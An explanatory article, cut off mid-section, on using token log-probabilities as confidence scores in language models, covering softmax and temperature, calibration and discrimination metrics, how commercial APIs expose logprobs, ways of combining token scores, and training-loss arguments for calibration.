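# Token log-probabilities as confidence measures in language models

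## Tokens, log-probabilities and what confidence means

A language model uses the text so far to compute how likely each possible next piece of text, or token, is. It writes by picking one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Token log-probabilities, or logprobs, are the logarithms of those probabilities. The model already computes them in producing every answer, and people often read them as a measure of confidence, taking a high value to mean that the answer is probably right and a low one to mean that somebody should check it. Automated systems need such a signal. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes chains of models in which the system acts, asks the user or stops depending on how confident it is. Researchers disagree about whether logprobs can provide this signal, and much of the disagreement is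 about what exactly the model is assigning probabilities to.

### From text to numbers

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) gives the example of "trumpet", which is one token, and "flugelhorn", which is four. Tokens also depend on capitals and spaces, so "World" at the start of a sentence and "world" in the middle of one are different tokens with separate probabilities. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb for English that a token is about three-quarters of a word.

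At each step the network produces one number for every token in its vocabulary. This number is the token's logit. It can be any real number, and only its distance from the other logits matters. A function named the softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p(token k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the logit of token k and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and that the vocabulary holds only three tokens, with invented logits of 5, 4 and 2.

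| Next token | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Probability at temperature 2 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 5.0 | 0.705 | −0.349 | 0.547 | 0.879 |
| Sydney | 4.0 | 0.259 | −1.349 | 0.331 | 0.119 |
| Melbourne | 2.0 | 0.035 | −3.349 | 0.122 | 0.002 |

A logprob of 0 would mean a probability of 1, and the further a logprob is below 0, the less likely the token is. The logits of "Canberra" and "Sydney" differ by 1, so their logprobs also differ by 1, which makes "Canberra" e (about 2.7) times as likely as "Sydney".

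The last two columns show the effect of temperature, a number T by which the software divides every logit before applying the softmax. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution and temperatures below 1 sharpen it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the probabilities become equal as T approaches infinity, and that the most likely option gets all the probability as T approaches 0. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the tokens. But the same network, given the same question, can put 0.547 or 0.879 on "Canberra", so a probability means little to a reader who does not know the temperature.

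Most answers run to more than one token. If x is the prompt and y is an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the chain rule of probability gives

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The sequence likelihood is the product of the probabilities of each token given the prompt and all the tokens before it. If the four tokens of the answer "The capital is Canberra" have probabilities 0.6, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the sequence likelihood is 0.41. Adding the four logprobs gives −0.89, which is the logarithm of 0.41. Software works with the sum because products of hundreds of small numbers soon become too small for a computer to store.

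When sampling at temperature 1, the model has a 0.41 chance of writing exactly these four tokens after this prompt. More than half of the missing 0.59 has nothing to do with geography. "The" has a probability of 0.6 because the model could well have opened some other way, perhaps with "Canberra", and been just as right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, describe the same ambiguity between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Longer answers also get lower products because they include more factors below 1, which is one reason researchers have devised several ways of combining token scores.

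### How training sets the probabilities

The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust it, token by token, to lower the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of −log p(next token), where the next token is the one that appears in the text. With the numbers in the table, the loss on that token is 0.349 if the passage continues with "Canberra" and 1.349 if it continues with "Sydney". The loss does not depend on which passage is true, so training on a document that contains the popular mistake raises the probability of "Sydney", just as training on a correct document raises the probability of "Canberra".

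Guo and colleagues cite a standard result that this loss is, on average, lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true conditional frequencies. The argument that pretraining yields calibrated probabilities rests on this result. For a language model, though, the frequencies are those of continuations. If 30 in every 100 passages that begin in a certain way continue with "Sydney", the ideal predictor gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.30. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of definitions for the field, similarly describes a language model as weighting strings by their probability of occurring in a particular language.

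Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised in November 2026, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the cross-entropy loss but applies it to example answers, usually ignoring the prompt tokens. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model on its own answers, shifting it towards those that a second model, fitted to human preferences, scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same aim but uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without the second model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces preferences with an automatic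 check, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests. Some developers now add a distillation stage, in which a single final model is trained to learn from several specialist models, though Lambert reports little consensus about it among laboratories.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models released with their training data and intermediate versions. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then trained on up to 100 billion more so that the models could handle long documents. Post-training followed, using SFT, DPO and RLVR. For the larger reasoning model, all the base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Though shorter, post-training matters a good deal for interpreting logprobs, because the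 result about matching frequencies applies to the cross-entropy loss, while reinforcement learning optimises the reward for a whole answer.

### Confidence as the chance of being right

The confidence that matters to a user is the probability that an answer is correct. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) write this as the probability of correctness given both the question and the answer. They warn that it differs from the sequence likelihood, which is the probability that the model produces that answer in the first place.

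The habit of reading a model's probability for an output as the chance that the output is correct comes from classifiers, an older kind of network for which it made sense. Guo and colleagues studied classifiers, such as a network that sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories. The softmax runs over the categories, and the training data pair each photograph with the right one, so the probability of the label "cat" estimates the chance that "cat" is correct. A language model uses the same softmax and the same loss, but its softmax runs over the vocabulary, and its "right answer" during pretraining is the next token of some document. The probability it learns to give a token therefore estimates how likely that token is to come next in such a document, rather than how likely an answer is to be correct.

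Besides its logprobs, a model can signal how confident it is by stating a figure in its answer, hedging or declining to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that only the sequence likelihood exists by construction, whereas somebody has to elicit or interpret the other signals. For any of these signals, the test needs a score between 0 and 1 for each answer and a verdict on whether the answer was right.

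### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the rate at which answers with that score are correct. In the usual example, from Guo and colleagues, 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so one correct answer, such as "Canberra", cannot show whether its confidence of 0.705 was appropriate.

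The most common measure of the failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts N answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, acc(m) is the share of them that are right, and conf(m) is their average confidence. If ten answers each have a confidence of 0.9 and six are right, they fall in one bin with a gap of |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3, so the ECE is 0.3 and the score is overconfident. If ten more answers are added at 0.5 and five are right, their bin has no gap and the ECE over all twenty falls to 0.15, although the first ten answers are no more trustworthy.

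ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each, and *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses a smoothed version without bins. ECE figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the method is the same. Because ECE is an average, it can also hide rare but severe errors, as *Beyond ECE* (2026) points out. For example, in a set of a thousand answers, a wrong answer with 0.99 confidence that is alone in its bin adds less than 0.001 to the ECE.

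Developers of current commercial models often don't publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include calibration results.

### Discrimination

A confidence score can be calibrated and still not help a user decide which answers to check. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right and every answer has a confidence of 0.6. The ECE is exactly 0, but the score lacks discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones.

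The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting as half a win. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A constant confidence of 0.5 always gives a Brier score of 0.25. The table compares three made-up confidence scores on the same ten answers, six right and four wrong. The ECE is computed with ten equal-width bins.

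| Score | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High for everything | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.374 | 1.0 | 0.361 |
| Flat | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.240 |
| Well spread | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 1.0 | 0.010 |

The score that is high for everything ranks the right answer above the wrong one in all 24 pairings. A user who rejected everything below 0.97 would keep the six right answers and discard the four wrong ones. Read as a probability, though, the score is badly misleading, since it gives the wrong answers a 95% chance of being right. The flat score has the best ECE of the three but carries no information about individual answers. Anyone choosing on ECE alone would pick it, even though the well-spread score is plainly the most useful.

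The Brier score correctly ranks the well-spread score first because it takes account of resolution as well as calibration. As *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, it splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. It equals the calibration error (here squared), minus the resolution, plus the uncertainty. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each level of confidence departs from the overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. The sum is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for the flat score and 0.01 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.01 for the well-spread score. The score that is high for everything has the same resolution as the well-spread one, but its calibration error of 0.361 outweighs it.

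*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's stated confidence, a behavioural measure of consensus and a signal from inside the network. Their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, which are statistically indistinguishable, but the consensus measure had more than twice the resolution of the stated confidence. The pooled figures for each signal come from somewhat different sets of questions, so the comparison is not clean, but it does show that similar ECEs don't guarantee similar resolution.

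Poor calibration is also much easier to repair than a flat score, one that barely differs between right and wrong answers. Guo and colleagues reduced an image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% by fitting a single number, the temperature, on held-out examples. No comparable fix exists for a flat score, because any correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, as *Beyond ECE* notes. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) observes that ECE treats a score as a probability of being correct, which a token score need not be, while AUROC uses only the ranking. This suggests judging logprobs separately on calibration and ranking, since a logprob could be useful for flagging likely errors even if it is a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is correct.

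### When the two probabilities agree

The probability that a model writes an answer, p(text | prompt), can serve as confidence without correction only if it equals the probability that the answer is correct once written, P(correct | text). *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025), a position paper against reading logprobs as probabilities of events, gives two conditions that are together sufficient for this when the model must predict something its prompt does not settle. The first is that the model's estimate of each outcome's probability matches how often that outcome occurs, and the second is that the model gives its answers in proportion to those estimates.

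The second condition, that a model gives each answer as often as that answer is likely to be right, is a strange one to want an assistant to meet. If the best available answer to a question has a 70% chance of being right, a model built to be right as often as possible gives that answer every time, not seven times in ten. The answer's likelihood is then 1, but its chance of being right is still 0.7. A base model comes closer to answering in proportion, but its proportions reflect its training text, including the mistakes, and it divides the probability of a claim among all the ways of wording it. This leaves open when, if ever, p(text | prompt) equals P(correct | text).

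## How log-probabilities are obtained and turned into one score

To compare log-probabilities with accuracy, researchers first need access to them, and some of the strongest commercial models don't provide it. Each token has its own log-probability, so researchers must then combine these into a single score. The choices at either step can change how well the log-probabilities appear to match accuracy, even for the same model and the same answers.

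### Reading what a model wrote and scoring what it did not

There are two ways to get logprobs for an answer. When the model writes the answer itself, the server can report the probability of each token the model picks. If the answer already exists, software can append it to the question, run the model once over the whole sequence, and read off the probability of each answer token given everything before it. This second method is called teacher forcing. *LUMOS* (2026) uses it to measure how strongly a model favours the correct answer to a question, even when the model would have written something else.

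Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and writes "Sydney". Reading the output gives the probability of "Sydney" and perhaps of a few alternatives, while scoring gives the probability of "Canberra" or any other sentence a researcher supplies. Anyone running an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can do both. OpenAI's chat interface returns logprobs only for tokens the model has written.

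### A request and its response

According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, a developer sends the prompt with `logprobs` set to true and, optionally, `top_logprobs` set to a whole number from 0 to 20. The response contains the answer and a list with one entry for each of its tokens. Each entry contains the token, its bytes (the numeric codes of its characters), its logprob, and the most likely tokens at that position with their logprobs. The chosen token may not come first among these, because sampling sometimes picks a less likely one.

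OpenAI's archived tutorial *Using logprobs* (2023) uses GPT-4o mini to sort headlines into Technology, Politics, Sports and Art. One headline is about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra. For the first token of the response, "Art" had a logprob of −0.028, a probability of 97.23%, and "Sports" had a logprob of −4.278, or 1.39%. The remaining 1.38% belonged to tokens whose logprobs were not requested.

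Each of these probabilities depends on the preceding text. In an example from Together AI, a company that hosts open models, the token " York" has a probability of 0.999998 because it follows "New". This high probability reflects the completion of a name already begun, so a developer who wants to measure the model's confidence in the city needs the probability of "New".

### Who returns logprobs in late 2026

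According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the logprob fields from a request unless they set the reasoning effort to `none`. Reasoning is the text that many recent models write for themselves before they answer. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide, and GPT-6.1 Sol have no `none` setting, so they never return logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can return them only with reasoning switched off, so the numbers describe a model that answers without reasoning first.

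Users have also reported faults where OpenAI permits logprobs. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a tester found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 failed with a server error when asked for two or more. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 had begun to accept requests for 20. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user reported that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list whenever the request also required a fixed answer format. OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, older models that do return logprobs, on January 14, 2027.

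Google added logprobs to its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Google Cloud documents one field that turns them on and another that sets the number of alternative tokens returned. LangChain, a software library, gives a range of 1 to 20 for the second field. In a forum post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a developer complains that Google's newer interface lacks both fields. Together AI returns up to 20 alternatives for the models it hosts.

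Anthropic runs an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's. The Chinese edition of its guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists `logprobs` among the fields the interface ignores. The English edition, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, warns that most unsupported fields produce no error, so a program can request logprobs, receive an answer without them and keep running.

Because of these limits, much of the evidence on logprobs comes from open models or from commercial models that their makers have since replaced. For example, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of measuring confidence across a wide range of models, but could apply the methods that need token probabilities only to open models, not to GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.

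### Five ways to misread the numbers

The cap of 20 alternatives matters most for entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one position. The formula is H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.6 and 400 others have 0.001 each. The entropy is 3.07, but a developer who sees only the top 20 probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1 gets 0.23. Cutting off the tail can never raise the estimate. The developer can still find the missing probability by subtracting the visible total from 1, which gives 0.38 here. OpenAI also reports a logprob of −9999.0 for any token outside the top 20. If a program averages the logprobs without checking for this value, one such token will reduce the score to zero.

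A server can compute logprobs before or after dividing the logits by the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, "Canberra" in the earlier example has a probability of 0.705 before the division and 0.879 after it. OpenAI's reference page does not specify which method it uses. The tutorial's code sets the temperature to 0, at which the top token would have a probability of exactly 1 after the division, but "Art" came back at 97.23%. GPT-4o mini's logprobs were therefore computed before the division at that time. For any other model that accepts a temperature, a developer can send the same prompt at two temperatures and see whether the logprobs of the first token change.

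The same request can also return slightly different log-probabilities on different runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that handles many requests together may add the same numbers in a different order each time. OpenAI's `seed` setting, now deprecated, is meant to make results repeatable but does not guarantee it. The differences are usually too small to matter unless two tokens are almost tied. In the tutorial, when GPT-4o mini continued "My least favorite TV show", "is" and "My" each had a probability of 49.25%. In such a case, a rounding error could determine which token the model writes and so change the rest of the output.

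The same word can be tokenized in more than one way. For one sentence in the tutorial, "because" appears twice among the alternatives, at 96.61% and 0.65%, presumably as two tokens that differ by a space. For the headline about a mayor, "Polit" appears below "Politics" because it begins another tokenization of the same label. The full probability of a string is the sum over all its tokenizations, but the sequence likelihood covers only the one the model used. The difference is often negligible ("Polit" had a probability of about one in nine million), but a developer who wants the probability of a short label should add up the probabilities of its variants.

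The last mistake often occurs in multiple-choice tests, when evaluators take whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" is most probable as the first token to be the model's answer. Suppose the first token is "The" with a probability of 0.90, "B" with 0.05, "A" with 0.03, and "C" and "D" with 0.01 each. After rescaling the four letters to sum to 1, the evaluator records "B" at 50%, although the model will most likely write "The correct answer is A". The rescaled probabilities describe only the 10% of cases in which the model replies with a bare letter. Similarly, when GPT-4o mini was asked in the tutorial to complete "My least favorite TV show is", it gave its highest probability, 61.94%, to "My", because it tended to start the sentence again. It is safer to let the model finish its answer and read the probability at the position where the letter appears.

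### Four formulas

After cleaning the list of logprobs, a developer has to choose how to combine them into one score. In the table, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of n tokens and Hᵢ is the entropy at that position.

| Score | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | exp(Σ log pᵢ) | The exact wording matters, so each extra token should lower the score |
| Length-normalised probability | exp((1/n) Σ log pᵢ) | Every token matters equally, and length should not count |
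| Minimum token probability | min pᵢ | An answer is as doubtful as its least likely token |
| Mean token entropy | (1/n) Σ Hᵢ | Spread among possible next tokens reflects doubt about the answer |

Many papers use the sum of the logprobs instead of the sequence likelihood, which gives the same ranking of answers. Many also report perplexity, which is 1 divided by the length-normalised probability and therefore ranks answers in reverse order. Unlike the other scores, mean token entropy does not depend on which token the model picked. If sampling picks a very unlikely token where one token had most of the probability, the other three scores fall but the entropy at that position stays low.

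The formulas can disagree sharply about the same numbers. The first two answers in the next table have equal sequence likelihoods.

| Answer | Sum of logprobs | Sequence likelihood | Length-normalised probability | Minimum token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five tokens: −0.05, −0.10, −2.30, −0.02, −0.03 | −2.50 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Ten tokens at −0.25 each | −2.50 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
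| The five tokens above plus five filler tokens at −0.01 each | −2.55 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.10 |

The five-token answer has one low-probability token, while the probabilities in the ten-token answer are all slightly low. If the low-probability token is a date, the minimum is probably the most useful of the three scores, since one wrong date makes the whole answer wrong. If it is an unusual adjective, the minimum is misleadingly low. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) points out that length normalisation has the same problem, because one rare word can lower the average of an otherwise confident answer. Without its third token, the five-token answer would score 0.95 instead of 0.61.

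In the third row, five predictable filler words, of the "as you may know" kind, raise the length-normalised probability from 0.61 to 0.77, although the date is no more probable than before. A verbose model can therefore get a higher confidence score than a terse one with the same knowledge. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls length normalisation an ad hoc solution and describes an alternative, TokenSAR, that replaces the plain average with a weighted one. TokenSAR removes each token in turn, uses a second model to measure how much the meaning changes, and gives more weight to the tokens whose removal changes it most. A date should then count for more than "as you may know", but the weights depend on the second model, which may measure the change in meaning wrongly.

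### The effect of length

A score normalised for length can still depend on length. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on up to 2,000 examples from each of several datasets for translation, news summarisation and school mathematics. They then fitted a straight line between each score and output length. Longer outputs looked less certain by sequence likelihood, as expected, but more certain by perplexity and mean token entropy, which are both normalised for length. The filler effect may well explain this reversal, if longer texts contain a larger share of predictable words.

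For translation, output length had almost no relation to quality, so both trends were spurious. Vashurin and colleagues removed them by subtracting from each score the value that the fitted line predicts for that length. This improved the scores' ranking of outputs, even for scores that were already adjusted for length.

In mathematics, though, accuracy fell as solutions grew longer, presumably because harder problems take more steps and each step can go wrong. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues add the genuine link between length and quality back into the score, which requires a set of marked examples. In *TokUR* (2025), dividing the log-likelihood by length lowered its AUROC on three sets of mathematics problems, and a score that ignored the model's probabilities and ranked shorter solutions higher was competitive. A sequence likelihood may therefore do well on mathematics largely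 because it reflects length, and ruling this out requires testing length alone as a rival score.

Answer length can also distort how answers are marked right or wrong. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight confidence scores using four small open models, four question-answering datasets and seven automatic marking methods. Changing only the marking method changed which confidence score came out best.

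ROUGE-L, a common marking method, can make sequence likelihood look better at detecting errors than it is. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the model's answer and a reference answer share in the same order, allowing gaps. The usual version also penalises words that the reference lacks. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", only one of the answer's six words matches. The answer scores 0.29, below the usual pass mark of 0.5, so the evaluation counts it as wrong even though it is correct. Sequence likelihood also penalises long answers, so its low score looks like a detected error. Santilli and colleagues found that length alone was a competitive confidence score under word-matching methods like this, but came last when a language model did the marking. Four people also marked each of 450 answers, and their verdicts agreed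 best with those of the language-model judges.

Marking errors do less harm if they are unrelated to the confidence score. Santilli and colleagues prove that random errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but leave the order of the scores intact unless the marking is very poor. By their formula, if one in ten "right" verdicts and one in ten "wrong" verdicts are mistaken, a score with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have 0.74, and one with 0.70 appears to have 0.66. Errors that depend on length can raise one score's measured AUROC and lower another's, and a larger sample does not correct this.

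### A comparison on generated code

Computer programs avoid the marking problem because an evaluator can run them. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested confidence scores on 1,711 programming problems, of which 1,055 were in Python, 386 in Java and 270 in SQL, a language for querying databases. Five commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three versions of Gemini 2.5) each wrote a solution to every problem, picking the most likely token at each step. A Python or Java solution counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. An SQL query counted as correct if its output matched the output of a reference query.

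Two of the scores require the probabilities of alternative tokens at each position. Probability margin is the average difference in probability between the most likely token and the second most likely. Token negentropy rescales the entropy of the top K alternatives so that 1 means certainty and 0 means that all K are equally likely. Bouchard and colleagues used both its average and its lowest value over the program. The table gives the AUROC of each score, averaged here over the five models.

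| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Probability margin | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Average token negentropy | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Minimum token negentropy | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

In all three languages, the two scores based on a program's weakest point outperform the three that average over the whole program. One wrong token can break a program, while most of the other tokens are brackets, keywords and repeated names that the model could hardly get wrong, so averaging dilutes the signal from the wrong token. The gap was widest for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, where the length-normalised probability had an AUROC of 0.58 and the minimum token negentropy 0.77. Minimum token negentropy was the best of the five scores in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and language. It was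 computed from only the top K alternatives, so an entropy estimate that is too low can still rank answers well.

None of the five did much better than guessing on Java or SQL. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that SQL's strict syntax gives nearly every token a high probability, whether or not the query is right. The highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations came from methods in which the model wrote ten more programs and a second model judged which of them did the same thing. These methods are related to semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, and they take far more compute than reading logprobs that the server has already computed.

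On Python, the calibration results reverse the order. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the length-normalised probability had a near-perfect ECE of 0.015, compared with 0.824 for the minimum token probability. But the model solved 91% of the Python problems, so giving every answer a score of about 0.9 would have produced a similarly low ECE. On SQL, where the same model was right only 45% of the time, the length-normalised probability was overconfident and its ECE rose to 0.521. The minimum token probability is underconfident on long programs, because a program with hundreds of tokens is likely to contain at least one improbable token. On Python it averaged only about 0.1, far below the model's 91% accuracy.

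## The case for reading token probabilities as confidence

The case for logprobs is strongest when the whole answer is one token, such as the letter of an option in a multiple-choice question. There is then no need to combine hundreds of token probabilities into one number, as there is when scoring a computer program. Pretraining penalises a model for any probability that is too high or too low, so a well-trained base model's probabilities should match how often each token comes next. If the text usually gives the right letter, the probability of a letter is also roughly the chance that the letter is right.

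### Why the loss favours accurate probabilities

The cross-entropy loss, or log loss, is a proper loss. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, call a loss proper if predicting an outcome's true probability gives the lowest loss on average. If an outcome occurs 70% of the time, a model that gives it probability p has a loss of −ln p when it occurs and −ln(1 − p) when it does not, so the average loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p) nats.

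| Predicted probability | Cost if the outcome occurs | Cost if it does not | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 |

If an outcome has a 70% chance of occurring, predicting 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the loss a little when it occurs and raises it much more when it doesn't. Many losses that sound reasonable are not minimized on average by predicting the true probability. If the loss were the distance between the prediction p and the outcome, the average loss would be 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1. A model trained on that loss would learn to assign probability 1 to anything more likely than not.

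Properness guarantees only that the best possible predictor is calibrated, and no real model is the best possible predictor. Błasiok and colleagues give an example of a model that minimises the log loss but is badly calibrated. One class of points is spread evenly from −3 to 1 on a line and the other from −1 to 3. Where they overlap, a point is equally likely to belong to either class, so the right prediction is 0.5. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and its best curve reaches about 0.8 near one edge of the overlap.

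Whether training makes a model calibrated depends on how easily the model could correct its own probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs would lower a strictly proper loss (one whose expected value is lowest only when the prediction matches the true probabilities). If the outcomes to which a model gives 0.9 occur only 70% of the time, replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 lowers the log loss by 0.154 nats per prediction, the difference between two rows of the table. A large neural network, unlike logistic regression, can probably make that replacement, since a few extra layers would be enough to compute it. Long training should therefore already have made such an easy improvement.

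The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues found overconfident were neural networks trained on the same loss as language models. Błasiok and colleagues argue that those classifiers went over small datasets until they fitted them almost perfectly, so a low training loss no longer meant a low loss on new pictures. Many language models see most of their training text only once, so their loss on new text is nearly the same as their training loss. A change that lowered the loss on new text would therefore have lowered the training loss too.

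### The rescaling argument

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short derivation of the same idea for language models, on the way to a lower bound on how often base models produce false statements. It deals with whole pieces of text. Let p be the distribution of the training text and q the distribution that the model has learned. Choose a threshold, and let A be the set of all texts to which the model gives a probability above it. (Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at 1 divided by the number of plausible but erroneous texts, though the derivation works for any value.)

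The share of the model's own output that falls in A is q(A), and the share of the training text that falls in A is p(A). The miscalibration at this threshold is the gap between them:

δ = |q(A) − p(A)|

Now multiply the probability of every text in A by a factor s, leave the others alone, and divide everything by the new total so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The new total is s·q(A) + 1 − q(A). Each training text in A gains ln s in log-probability, and every training text loses the logarithm of the new total, so the average loss becomes

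L(s) = L(1) − p(A) ln s + ln(s·q(A) + 1 − q(A))

The derivative of this at s = 1 is q(A) − p(A), which has size δ. If δ is not zero, a slight rescaling in one direction lowers the loss. So if no such rescaling can lower a model's loss, δ must be 0.

For example, suppose 90% of a model's output falls in A but only 70% of the training text does. The slope is 0.2, so lowering s below 1 reduces the loss. The loss is lowest at s ≈ 0.26, where the model puts 70% of its output in A. This saves 0.154 nats, the same as moving a single forecast from 0.9 to 0.7.

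This property is much weaker than a low ECE. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gives every text the same probability also has δ = 0, although it has learned nothing about the language. They compare the property with a minimal test for a weather forecaster, which checks only whether the average forecast matches the share of rainy days, perhaps just on days when the forecast was above some threshold. If a forecaster says 90% on days when it rains 70% of the time and, equally often, 60% on days when it rains 80% of the time, the average forecast and the share of rainy days are both 75%. The forecaster passes, yet the ECE is 0.2. Repeating the derivation at every threshold would catch such a case, but it would require a model that could make each of those separate adjustments and had been trained long enough to have made them all.

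In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how much correcting a model's next-token probabilities would lower its loss. They fitted corrections for 45 base models with between 7 million and 72 billion parameters. The corrections could use the probabilities but not the text. On web pages collected in August 2026, no correction lowered any model's loss by as much as 0.34%. For the 23 models with a reported expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the top token's probability and its accuracy was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points. A more flexible correction might have lowered the loss further, but errors of this size are very small compared with those in most of the literature on confidence.

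A model can be well calibrated on tokens without being knowledgeable. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that a model which ignored its prompt and always predicted each token's overall frequency in the language would be fully calibrated. Its probabilities would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, as would a score that gave every answer 0.6.

### From the next token to the right answer

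These results concern ordinary text, where the next token usually doesn't answer a question. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) observes that next-token calibration becomes meaningful for answers when one token is the entire response, as in true/false and multiple-choice questions.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this in 2022. They used base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, which are small or middling by today's standards. Each prompt contained a question, options labelled (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the word "Answer:". They took the probability the model assigned to each letter as its confidence in that option. The questions came from BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and several other tests, including MMLU, which covers 57 school, university and professional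 subjects.

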